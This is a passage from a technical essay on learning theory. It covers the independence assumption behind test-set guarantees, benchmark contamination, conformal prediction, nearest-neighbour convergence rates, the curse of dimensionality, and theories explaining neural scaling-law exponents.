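In the extreme case, a test set of 10,000 copies of one item carries as much information as the single item. More often, dependence comes in clusters, such as ten questions about the same passage or ten photographs of the same dog. Suppose $n$ losses fall into clusters of size $m$, and two losses in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. Each loss then shares some of its variation with $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the average by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The effective sample size is

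$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 10,000 items in clusters of ten and a within-cluster correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, the effective sample size is $10{,}000/5.5$, or about 1,800. The standard error is 2.3 times what it would be if the clusters were ignored. Since $\rho$ is an estimate, a more cautious analyst can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 1,000 cluster averages, provided the clusters are independent of each other. This gives a margin of 4.3 points, whatever the value of $\rho$.

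Measurements taken over time are usually dependent too, but this matters less if the dependence fades. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, study sequences in which dependence on the past shrinks exponentially as the gap between examples grows. They prove that a certain kind of large network, trained by gradient descent, still learns a smooth target at essentially the same rate as from i.i.d. data. Roughly speaking, examples far enough apart are almost independent, and the necessary gap grows slowly with the sample size. The theorem assumes that all examples have the same distribution and that the new example is independent of the training sequence, so it does not cover forecasting tomorrow's value from data that end today.

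### Duplicates, reuse and contamination

The hold-out bound also requires the test items to be independent of the function under test. Test items that also occur in the training set break this condition. If 10 percent of the test items are such duplicates, and a network has memorised them and answers 80 percent of the others correctly, it will score 82 percent. A larger test set with the same share of duplicates makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the two-point excess.

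Repeated use of a test set has a similar effect. Seldin describes a developer who tests one method, dislikes the result, tries a neural network and keeps it because its test loss is lower. That test loss is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the same data helped to choose the network. If the developer had fixed 1,000 candidates in advance, the uniform bound's margin of 2.3 points would still hold for all of them. But developers usually look at a score before they decide what to build next. A thousand decisions, each depending on whether the last score improved, can lead to $2^{1000}$ different final models, and the uniform bound over all of them gives a margin of 19 points. This is a worst case, and the actual gap between test loss and expected loss may be much smaller.

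Contamination means that test material has entered the training data. It is hard to avoid for language models because developers train them on text and code from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and declared that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) and *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) describe the findings. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 percent (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

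Only the contamination violates independence. The faulty tests amount to wrong labels, and an i.i.d. sample of wrong labels gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Contamination tends to raise scores while faulty tests lower them, but the two errors may not cancel, and their sizes may differ between models.

### What a random split hides

Most test sets come from a random split of the collected data, which ensures that training and test data share the same distribution. In their lecture notes on neural networks, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) call this shared distribution the main assumption of statistical learning theory and note that the assumption excludes distribution shift by definition.

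Suppose a team has a million photographs, trains on a random 900,000, and tests on a random 10,000 of the remaining 100,000. The test photographs are not quite independent, because none can appear twice, but Hoeffding's inequality also holds for sampling without replacement. As Seldin explains, if the first picks have an unusually high average loss, the items left over have an unusually low one, so later picks tend to pull the average back. With 95 percent confidence, the measured accuracy is therefore within 1.4 points of the accuracy on all 100,000, even if every photograph came from the same camera on the same afternoon.

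This guarantee requires only a good random number generator, but it applies only to the collection. Shuffling spreads the collection's peculiarities over both parts, so the test cannot show how the collection differs from the photographs users will submit later. The test also cannot account for changes that the predictions themselves cause, as when congestion forecasts lead operators to reroute traffic.

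How the data are split also determines what the test measures. If the million photographs show 100,000 dogs ten times each, a random split leaves other photographs of nearly every test dog in the training set, so the test measures accuracy on new photographs of familiar dogs. To measure accuracy on new dogs, the team has to keep all photographs of each dog on the same side of the split. For dated product reviews, Seldin suggests training on earlier reviews and testing on later ones if the developer wants to know how performance varies over time. This split gives up the guarantee, but the test resembles later use more closely.

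### Averages and rare failures

Risk is an average, so we can know it exactly without knowing which inputs the model gets wrong. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy may be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1 percent of the inputs. A test set of 10,000 contains about 100 members of that group, and the hold-out bound for an error rate measured on 100 examples is about 14 percentage points.

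Testing can also miss rare failures. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, 10,000 tests show no failure with probability $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which remains above 5 percent until $p$ reaches about 0.03 percent. A perfect result on 10,000 tests is therefore compatible, at the 95 percent level, with up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion at the same level, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

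Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from much smaller tests. Language models sample their outputs at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one in a small fraction of repetitions. The researchers estimate this fraction, which they call the query's elicitation probability $p$, and study how the largest values grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the scale of deployment.

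For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts of the risk over 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of cases. Across all the sizes tested, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was that close 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates for a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous failure.

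The method relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail that i.i.d. sampling does not guarantee. It also assumes that test and deployment queries have the same distribution. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by dividing one pool of generated queries into simulated tests and deployments. Real users might send kinds of queries that the pool lacks.

### Whether anyone can verify the assumption

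Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption "even in principle". Sample sizes and differences between training and test performance are observable, but a fixed, unknown distribution that generates all data independently is a theoretical construct. They complain that terms such as "out-of-distribution" blur this distinction. Statistical tests can detect particular departures from the assumption, such as a trend between the first and second halves of a dataset. But data that pass one test may fail another, and tests on data already collected can't check future data.

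They propose deriving bounds without probability. Let $L(S,f)$ be the average loss of $f$ on a dataset $S$. A generalisation bound in their sense has the form

$$L(S_{\text{out}},f)\le L(S_{\text{in}},f)+\text{dissim}(S_{\text{out}},S_{\text{in}}),$$

where $S_{\text{in}}$ is the training set, $S_{\text{out}}$ is any other dataset, and the last term measures how dissimilar they are.

In the simplest case, the learner chooses the function with the smallest norm among all those that fit the training data exactly. For a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the norm is the length of $w$. The squared error on a new example equals $D^2$ times the increase in squared norm needed to fit that example as well, where $D$ is the distance from the new input to the nearest linear combination of training inputs.

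Suppose the only training example is the input $(1,0)$ with label 1. The learner picks $w=(1,0)$. If the new input is $(0,1)$ with label 2, the learner predicts 0, and its squared error is 4. Fitting both examples requires $w=(1,2)$, which raises the squared norm from 1 to 5. Since $D=1$, the formula also gives 4. If the new input is $(1,\,0.1)$ with label 1.2, fitting both examples again requires $w=(1,2)$, but $D$ is 0.1 and the squared error is 0.04.

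Raginsky and Recht add the i.i.d. assumption at the end of their argument. Suppose some function of norm $B$ fits all the data, and no input is longer than $r$. As examples arrive, the norm of the learner's solution never decreases and never exceeds $B$. The increases in squared norm over $n$ steps therefore add up to at most $B^2$, so they average at most $B^2/n$. If the examples are i.i.d., the expected loss on the next example is also the expected loss on any future one. It follows that at some sample size up to $n$, the expected loss is at most $r^2B^2/n$, a standard result of learning theory. The argument about norms holds for any data, and the i.i.d. assumption is needed only to relate the loss on the next example to the loss on later ones.

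This clarifies what the i.i.d. assumption contributes, but prediction still requires an assumption. In the example, the increase in norm depends on the new label, so nobody can calculate it in advance. Raginsky and Recht accept that any claim about new data needs some assumption about how the new data relate to the old. Their detailed results also concern problems with more mathematical structure than training a large network usually has. They note that some probabilistic bounds have no straightforward counterpart of this kind.

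The i.i.d. assumption seems justified for curated data drawn at random from a finite list. When a polling organisation draws names from a register with a random number generator, the procedure makes the draws independent, and an auditor can inspect it. Benchmark builders who remove duplicates and sample at random from a large collection are in a similar position. Future inputs are not drawn from a list, so a developer who expects test accuracy to carry over to later use needs a separate reason, based on knowledge of the application, to believe that those inputs will be similar to the test data.

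### Guarantees that need less

The sum of the norm increases in Raginsky and Recht's argument stays below $B^2$ in whatever order the examples arrive. Online learning looks for guarantees of this kind. The learner predicts one label at a time, sees the correct answer and may then revise its predictor. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f_t(x_t),y_t)\;-\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f(x_t),y_t),$$

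where $f_t$ is the predictor it used in round $t$ and $\mathcal F$ is a fixed set of candidates. Regret compares the learner with the best single candidate in hindsight.

With $M$ candidates and losses between 0 and 1, one method gives each candidate a weight that shrinks exponentially with its accumulated loss, and picks a candidate at random in proportion to the weights. If the rate of shrinking suits the number of rounds $T$, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{\ln M/(2T)}$, which is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds. This bound holds for every sequence of examples, including one that an opponent fixed in advance to mislead the learner. The formula closely resembles the uniform bound, but it limits regret rather than loss, so if every candidate is wrong half the time, a learner with zero regret is also wrong half the time. The learner must also receive the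 correct answers as it goes along. Raginsky and Recht point out that if the examples are i.i.d., a bound on regret converts into a bound on expected loss for new examples.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, needs only exchangeability. It turns the output of any trained classifier into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90 percent. The user sets aside 999 labelled examples that were not used in training and scores the classifier's error on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct label. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new example is exchangeable with the 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls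 among the lowest 900 with probability 90 percent, and ties can only raise this probability.

The argument holds for any classifier, although a poor one produces large sets that are of little use. Like risk, the 90 percent is an average, so coverage may be much lower for a small group of inputs. If a hospital calibrates the method on its own patients, the guarantee holds for its next patient as long as that patient is exchangeable with them. It does not hold for patients at another hospital unless they too are exchangeable with the calibration group.

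## How the two assumptions combine, and how much data they require

The nearest-neighbour predictor is about the simplest learner that uses both assumptions. It stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest training input. Suppose the target $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and every training label is exact. If $x'$ is the training input closest to $x$, the predictor outputs $f(x')$, and its error is

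$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le L\,\|x'-x\|.$$

This inequality follows from smoothness alone and holds for any training set. But it is only useful if $x'$ is close to $x$, which smoothness does not ensure.

Let $p(r)$ be the probability that a random input lands within distance $r$ of $x$. If the $n$ training inputs are i.i.d., the probability that all of them land further away is

$$(1-p(r))^n\le e^{-n\,p(r)}.$$

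If the inputs fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, then $p(r)=c\,r^d$ for small $r$ and some constant $c$. The probability of a miss drops to 5 percent when $c\,r^d=3/n$. So with 95 percent confidence, the error at $x$ is at most

$$L\left(\frac{3}{c\,n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The distance to the nearest example shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, and halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples.

For example, suppose the inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, whose opposite faces are joined so that it has no edges, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. No two points are more than 0.5 apart. With a million uniformly distributed examples, the median distance from a new input to the nearest example is 0.0004 in two dimensions, 0.12 in ten and 0.43 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions a randomly chosen example is typically 0.50 away, so the nearest of the million is not much closer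 than a typical one.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to neural networks. Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant $K$ as a function of its input and fits every training label exactly, so it agrees with the target at $x'$. Between $x'$ and $x$ the network's output changes by at most $K\|x'-x\|$ and the target by at most $L\|x'-x\|$, so the error at $x$ is at most $(K+L)\|x'-x\|$. This bound also shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ if $K$ stays bounded as the training set grows. Unlike the nearest-neighbour bound, it requires the network to be smooth as well as the target.

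### What happens without one of the assumptions

Suppose the inputs form an endless list, and a fair coin toss permanently fixes the label of each one. A learner then can't use one input's label to predict another's, however close the two inputs are. It can still memorise the inputs it has seen, so its error goes to zero as it sees more examples. But $n$ examples contain at most $n$ different inputs, so the unseen inputs have at least the combined probability of everything outside the $n$ most common. On those inputs, any guess is wrong half the time on average. If the probability outside the $n$ most common inputs is $1/\log_2(n+2)$, any learner has an expected error of at least 2.5 percent after a million examples and at least 1.25 percent after a trillion. For any rate of decline, however slow, there is a distribution over the list for which the error falls more slowly.

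This fits the general theory that *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) summarises. Starting with the statistician Charles Stone in 1977, researchers proved that some learning rules approach the lowest achievable error in any finite-dimensional space, with no assumption about the target. Proving how fast they do so requires assuming smoothness or a similar condition.

If the target is smooth but the distribution shifts, the inequality still holds, but the distance to the nearest training example may not shrink as $n$ grows. Suppose every training input lies between 0 and ½, and the new input is 1. The nearest example is at least ½ away however large $n$ is, so the bound on the error never falls below $L/2$. Dependence among the training examples can have the same effect, for example if all $n$ are copies of one input.

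Even under both assumptions, a learner can predict poorly in rarely sampled regions. *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (2019) gives an example on a line. Inputs fall between −1 and 0 with probability $1-1/m$ and between $m$ and $m+1$ with probability $1/m$. The target is 0 throughout the first region and either $m$ or $-m$ throughout the second. Since the regions are at least $m$ apart, both versions of the target have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

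Now let $m=n$. For large $n$, there is a 37 percent chance that no training input comes from the far region. The data then don't determine the sign there, so the learner's squared error in that region, averaged over the two possible targets, is at least $m^2$. Multiplying by the region's probability gives a risk of at least $m$. The expected risk is therefore at least about $0.37n$, which grows with the sample size. For any fixed $m$, the training set eventually includes inputs from the far region as $n$ grows. But a guarantee that covers all such distributions requires some limit on how much probability lies in remote, sparsely sampled regions.

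### The best achievable rate

Real labels often contain noise, and a predictor that copies one label also copies its noise. Averaging the labels of the $k$ nearest neighbours reduces the noise but brings in examples from further away. For a Lipschitz target and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error is roughly

$$L^2\left(\frac kn\right)^{2/d}+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

The two terms balance when $k$ grows as $n^{2/(2+d)}$, and the squared error then falls as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$.

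No method can do better in general. In 1982 Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that for targets with smoothness $s$ in $d$ dimensions, the best achievable squared error falls as

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from:

1. Cut the unit cube into cells of width $h$, and let the target have a small bump in each cell that points either up or down. Smoothness $s$ allows bumps with a height of about $h^s$.
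2. Averaging $k$ noisy labels reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt k$, so telling up from down takes about $h^{-2s}$ labels in each cell.
3. There are $h^{-d}$ cells, and the direction of one bump gives no information about the others. The learner therefore needs about $n=h^{-(2s+d)}$ examples.
4. With fewer, it gets many of the bumps wrong, and its squared error is about $h^{2s}$, which equals $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$.

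Halving the squared error thus multiplies the required data by $2^{1+d/(2s)}$:

| Dimension | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 100 | $2^{51}\approx2.3\times10^{15}$ | $6.7\times10^{7}$ | 64 |

This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. It persists even with exact labels, so noise is not the main cause. One example per cell is then enough, and the squared error falls as $n^{-2s/d}$, but this reduces the number of examples needed by only a further factor of two each time the squared error halves. Extra smoothness helps much more, because the number of examples needed depends on the ratio of $d$ to $s$.

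A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If the target were merely Lipschitz in those numbers, halving the squared error could take $2^{1537}$ times as much data. Yet networks learn to classify these photographs well from 50,000 examples. Stone's rate describes the hardest targets in the class, so the targets people care about must be easier in some way.

### Targets with many variations

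The bumps in Stone's problem are unrelated to each other. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) considers targets that vary just as much but follow a simple rule, and argues that a learner relying only on smoothness still needs a great many examples.

Their argument concerns methods that predict with a weighted sum over the training inputs,

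$$\hat f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures similarity and fades with distance, for example as $e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. Near $x$, the learned function depends mostly on the training examples near $x$. If the target goes up and down many times, such a learner needs examples around every rise and fall. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that the difficulty comes from the target's variability more than from its dimension. A sine wave with a thousand periods needs thousands of examples even on a line.

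A chequerboard shows how quickly this gets worse with dimension. A cell is black if the whole-number parts of its coordinates add up to an odd number. With eight cells per side, there are 64 cells in two dimensions and about a billion in ten. As with parity, copying a neighbouring cell's label always gives the wrong answer, so a local learner needs an example in nearly every cell, even though the rule fits in one line of code.

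Bengio and colleagues point out that such functions may have low Kolmogorov complexity, and suggest that non-local algorithms could learn them without very specific prior knowledge. The transformer that learned modular addition supports this, since training produced a representation in which the target was smooth. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility of learning highly variable functions, but implies that smoothness in the original coordinates can't explain how they are learned.

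### Assumptions that reduce the cost

The most common explanation is that real inputs have a low intrinsic dimension. Suppose a fixed camera films a desk lamp with two joints. Each frame contains thousands of pixels, but two angles determine all of them, so the frames lie on a two-dimensional surface. The probability $p(r)$ then shrinks as $r^2$, and the distance to the nearest training frame shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, even if the learning algorithm is given no information about the surface. The explanation also requires the target to vary smoothly along the surface and new inputs to lie on it.

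*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) cites estimates of intrinsic dimension of about 20 for CIFAR-100 and about 40 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These are far below the pixel counts, but for a Lipschitz target, halving the squared error would still take about 2,000 times as much data at 20 dimensions and about two million times as much at 40. Low intrinsic dimension therefore probably isn't enough without higher smoothness or some other kind of structure.

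Compositional structure is another possibility. Poggio and colleagues (2017) studied targets built as a tree of simple functions, such as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_4)=g_3\big(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_2(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

Each $g$ has only two arguments, so approximating it is a two-dimensional problem. A deep network whose layers follow the tree needs a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of inputs, whereas the general bound for a network with one hidden layer grows exponentially. For data, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the squared error depends on the hardest component and how many arguments it has. If 100 inputs combine in pairs through Lipschitz functions, the squared error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times the data instead of $2^{51}$ times. A nearest-neighbour predictor doesn't benefit from this structure, because it still needs an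 example close in all 100 coordinates.

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem concerns sparsely connected networks that fit the training data nearly as well as any network of their kind could, but it does not show that gradient descent finds them. For example, parity on 100 bits is compositional in this sense because it is a tree of two-bit functions, each returning 1 if its two inputs differ. A small network can therefore compute parity, even though its average sensitivity is as high as possible, but the existence of that network does not show whether training will find one.

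Barron (1993) instead restricted how much the target oscillates. Write the target as a combination of waves, and let $C$ be the sum of their amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency. Barron proved that for inputs in a ball of radius $r$, some network with one hidden layer of $N$ units has a mean squared error of at most

$$\frac{(2rC)^2}{N},$$

whatever the dimension. The proof shows that such a target is, up to scaling, an average over infinitely many possible hidden units. If we draw $N$ units at random from the corresponding distribution, the squared error of their average falls as $1/N$, as in any random sample, and at least one draw must be as good as the expected result.

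The dimension can still affect the error through $C$, which grows exponentially with $d$ for some families of functions. About $d/2$ derivatives are enough to make $C$ finite, but Stone's formula already gives a squared error of $n^{-1/2}$ for a target with $s=d/2$. Barron's condition also covers many functions with fewer derivatives. For a single wave, $C$ is the amplitude times the frequency, however many coordinates the wave depends on.

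### Scaling laws as a test

All three assumptions could explain why learning is feasible, but which of them hold for real data is an empirical question. Researchers have looked for evidence in scaling laws, which describe how test loss often falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, or as a similar power of the number of examples. If intrinsic dimension limits learning, it should determine the exponent $\alpha$.

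Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a prediction for networks with unlimited data. They suppose that a network with $N$ parameters divides a $d$-dimensional manifold into about $N$ cells of width $h$, so that $N=h^{-d}$. If it stored one value per cell, its error on a Lipschitz target would be about $h$ and its squared error $h^2=N^{-2/d}$. But networks that replace negative numbers with zero are piecewise linear, and a linear piece can match a target with bounded second derivatives to within about $h^2$. The squared error is then $h^4$, which gives

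$$\alpha\approx\frac4d .$$

Sharma and Kaplan call the theory conjectural. They also expect $\alpha$ to be larger than $4/d$ when the target has special structure.

To test the theory, they used randomly initialised "teacher" networks to generate labels from 2 to 19 input features, and trained "student" networks of different sizes to reproduce them. They separately estimated $d$ using the activations in each student's last hidden layer. For each activation vector, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest neighbour. In theory, this ratio exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so half of the ratios should exceed 1.41 if $d=2$, but only 1.04 if $d=20$.

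The measured dimension closely matched $4/\alpha$. The theory also correctly predicted the results for other losses and targets. When the loss was the $p$-th power of the error, the exponent was close to $2p/d$. When the target was the sum of a function of three inputs and another of six, the measured dimension was close to the total for both parts, but $4/\alpha$ was close to the dimension of the larger part alone. The students apparently learned the two parts separately, as the compositional explanation would suggest. These results are strong, but the targets were unusually favourable because another network had generated them.

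The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Results from small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 fit $4/\alpha=d$ quite well, but even the smallest network did worse on test data than on training data, so the experiment did not match the theory's assumption of unlimited data. The trends on three other image datasets were less regular.

Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to the number of training examples. When the network is much larger than the dataset, they expect performance to be "resolution-limited", meaning that the spacing between examples determines the loss. For generic targets they again predict an exponent of $4/d$, which equals the exponent $2s/d$ for exact labels with $s=2$. When the dataset is much larger than the network, they predict a "variance-limited" regime, in which the gap between the loss and its limiting value shrinks as $1/n$ in any dimension. Experiments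 on several image datasets confirmed this exponent of 1.

The resolution-limited exponent again followed $4/d$ in teacher-student experiments, but Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear". They found that merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures strongly affected it. Noise moves pictures off any low-dimensional surface, so together the findings suggest that the geometry of the inputs matters more than how finely the labels divide them.

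### The dimension of language

The evidence for the theory is weaker for language. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of about 0.076 for the number of parameters in language models, which implies a dimension of $4/0.076\approx53$ if $\alpha=4/d$. Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension of GPT-2's final-layer activations at more than 90, but they warn that their estimates are reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. The measured exponent and estimated dimension are consistent with $\alpha\ge4/d$, but a wide range of other exponents would be too. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), Sharma and Kaplan found only about seven dimensions. They concluded that a single intrinsic dimension may not describe the data well.

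Havrilla and Liao prove that the best-fitting transformer of a suitable size has a squared error of at most about $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ for $s$ up to 1, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. If language is a Lipschitz problem ($s = 1$), the exponent should be $2/(2+d)$ for the number of examples and $2/d$ for the number of parameters. They trained networks with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. Using estimates of $d$ from the final-layer activations, they predicted all three data exponents to within 0.02 and correctly predicted that TinyStories would have the largest.

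This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because all three measured exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, and guessing 0.125 every time would have been within 0.025 of each. The predictions for model size were less accurate. An intrinsic dimension of about 16, one of the estimates for the web text, gives an exponent of 0.13, compared with the published 0.076.

Havrilla and Liao estimated $d$ at about 13 to 20, far below the figure of more than 90 for a similar kind of model. One reason may be the estimator, since Sharma and Kaplan found that the method Havrilla and Liao later used gives lower values and probably underestimates $d$. Sampling may also matter. Tokens from the same passage seem to lie on a much lower-dimensional surface, and Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each document, whereas Sharma and Kaplan took one from each text sequence.

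Estimates of the dimension from the exponent depend on how the models were trained and how the curve was fitted. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the formula $d=2/\alpha$ and obtains about 5.7 from Chinchilla, a 2022 scaling study in which researchers balanced model size against the amount of data. The paper attributes Kaplan and colleagues' smaller exponent to large models that had too little training. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out that text is partly unpredictable, so the loss levels off above zero. Researchers who fit a straight line on logarithmic axes without subtracting this floor can underestimate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Havrilla and Liao fitted such lines, so their measured exponents may be too low, and the close match with theory may be partly a coincidence.

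Smoothness is uncertain too. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. It infers the target's smoothness from how loss falls with model size and again from how loss falls with data, and the two values do not match exactly. The paper suggests this is because the two kinds of scaling depend on different parts of the error. But if $s$ and $d$ are both uncertain, many combinations of them fit any one exponent.

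### Whether the data lie on a manifold

These estimates all assume that the data have a dimension. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this assumption for token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to tokens in its first layer. On a manifold that does not curve too sharply, the number of tokens within a small distance $r$ of a given token should grow as $r^d$. On logarithmic axes, this growth is a straight line with slope $d$. If the slope changes significantly as $r$ grows, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

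All four tested models had such tokens: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B. These are about 0.1 percent of each vocabulary, but failing to reject the hypothesis for the other tokens is not evidence that it holds for them. The variation in dimension between tokens may be a larger problem for scaling theory. At small distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less and a quarter had 531 or more.

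Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. A rejection can mean either that the embeddings do not form a manifold or that they form one with very high curvature. The test also concerns the first layer, whereas the scaling studies mainly used activations from the last layer, after the network has combined each token with its context. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities in the embeddings can persist into the output of a typical transformer under certain conditions. They predict less stable responses to prompts that contain the affected tokens, but leave testing this to later experiments.

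The nearest-neighbour argument depends only on the probability $p(r)$ that an example lands within a distance $r$, so the inputs do not have to lie on a manifold. It would work just as well for inputs on several intersecting surfaces of different dimensions. With enough data, most of the error would come from the surfaces with the highest dimension. Robinson and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger objection to summarising language with one value of $d$ than to the claim that language has far fewer degrees of freedom than raw coordinates.

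### Power laws without a manifold

Two studies from 2026 question whether scaling laws are evidence about geometry. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 randomly placed links. The task is to predict the next point, which amounts to learning a table of probabilities, and the data contain no power laws. The loss still approached its floor as a power law, with average exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A learner that only counted how often each step occurs would have an exponent of 1 for data. Power laws can arise in a problem that wasn't designed to have a smooth manifold behind it, so finding a power law in language isn't enough to show that such a manifold exists.

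Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict data exponents for text without using distance or dimension. Their explanation is that more data lets a model make use of longer contexts:

1. The statistical correlation between two tokens falls with the number of positions $k$ between them, roughly as $k^{-\beta}$.
2. In a corpus of $n$ tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations are about $n^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a separation of about $n^{1/(2\beta)}$.
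3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $k$, approaches its minimum as $k^{-\gamma}$.
4. If the model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, the avoidable part of its loss falls as $n^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured correlations directly from the text and estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. The formula then gave exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles, with no further parameters to fit. Both predictions were consistent with the learning curves of the transformers they trained. For TinyStories, however, Havrilla and Liao had measured an exponent below 0.15, so the exponent that both theories are meant to explain seems to depend on how researchers train the models and fit the curves.

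The assumption in step 4 excludes learners that rely on smoothness alone. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because longer contexts have more dimensions and these methods would suffer from the curse of dimensionality. They assume that deep networks avoid this problem and support the assumption with experiments, but they do not explain how deep networks do so. Their experiments covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000.

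## How smooth trained networks are

The architecture of a large network doesn't force it to be smooth. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, the same image network that fitted random labels reached about 86 percent accuracy on test images when they trained it on the true labels. Their networks could even fit images of random noise.

A network's ability to fit any labels does not show how sharply its output varies between the training examples. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained networks to zero error on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. The closest two of 1,000 such strings typically differ in about six bits, so the training set contains no two strings that differ in a single bit. A function that fits every label can therefore be constant around each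 training string or change with every flipped bit. A trained network's inductive bias determines which of these it resembles.

### Low frequencies first

Networks tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones, which researchers call spectral bias. One can observe it by splitting a network's error into waves of different frequencies and tracking each wave during training. The low-frequency errors disappear early, and some high-frequency error often remains after the loss has almost stopped falling. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, review the standard explanation, which goes as follows for squared loss:

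1. Let $r_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on example $i$. Gradient descent changes each weight $\theta_p$ in proportion to $-\sum_i r_i\,\partial f_\theta(x_i)/\partial\theta_p$.
2. These changes move the output at any input $x$ in proportion to $-\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,r_i$, where
$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla f_\theta(x')$$
and $\nabla f_\theta(x)$ lists the derivatives of the output at $x$ with respect to every weight. The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a correction at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$.
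3. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. The list of errors then follows a linear equation, $dr/dt=-\Theta r$, and splits into independent directions, the eigenvectors of the kernel.
4. The error along direction $k$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_k t}$, where $\lambda_k$ is the corresponding eigenvalue and $t$ is training time.

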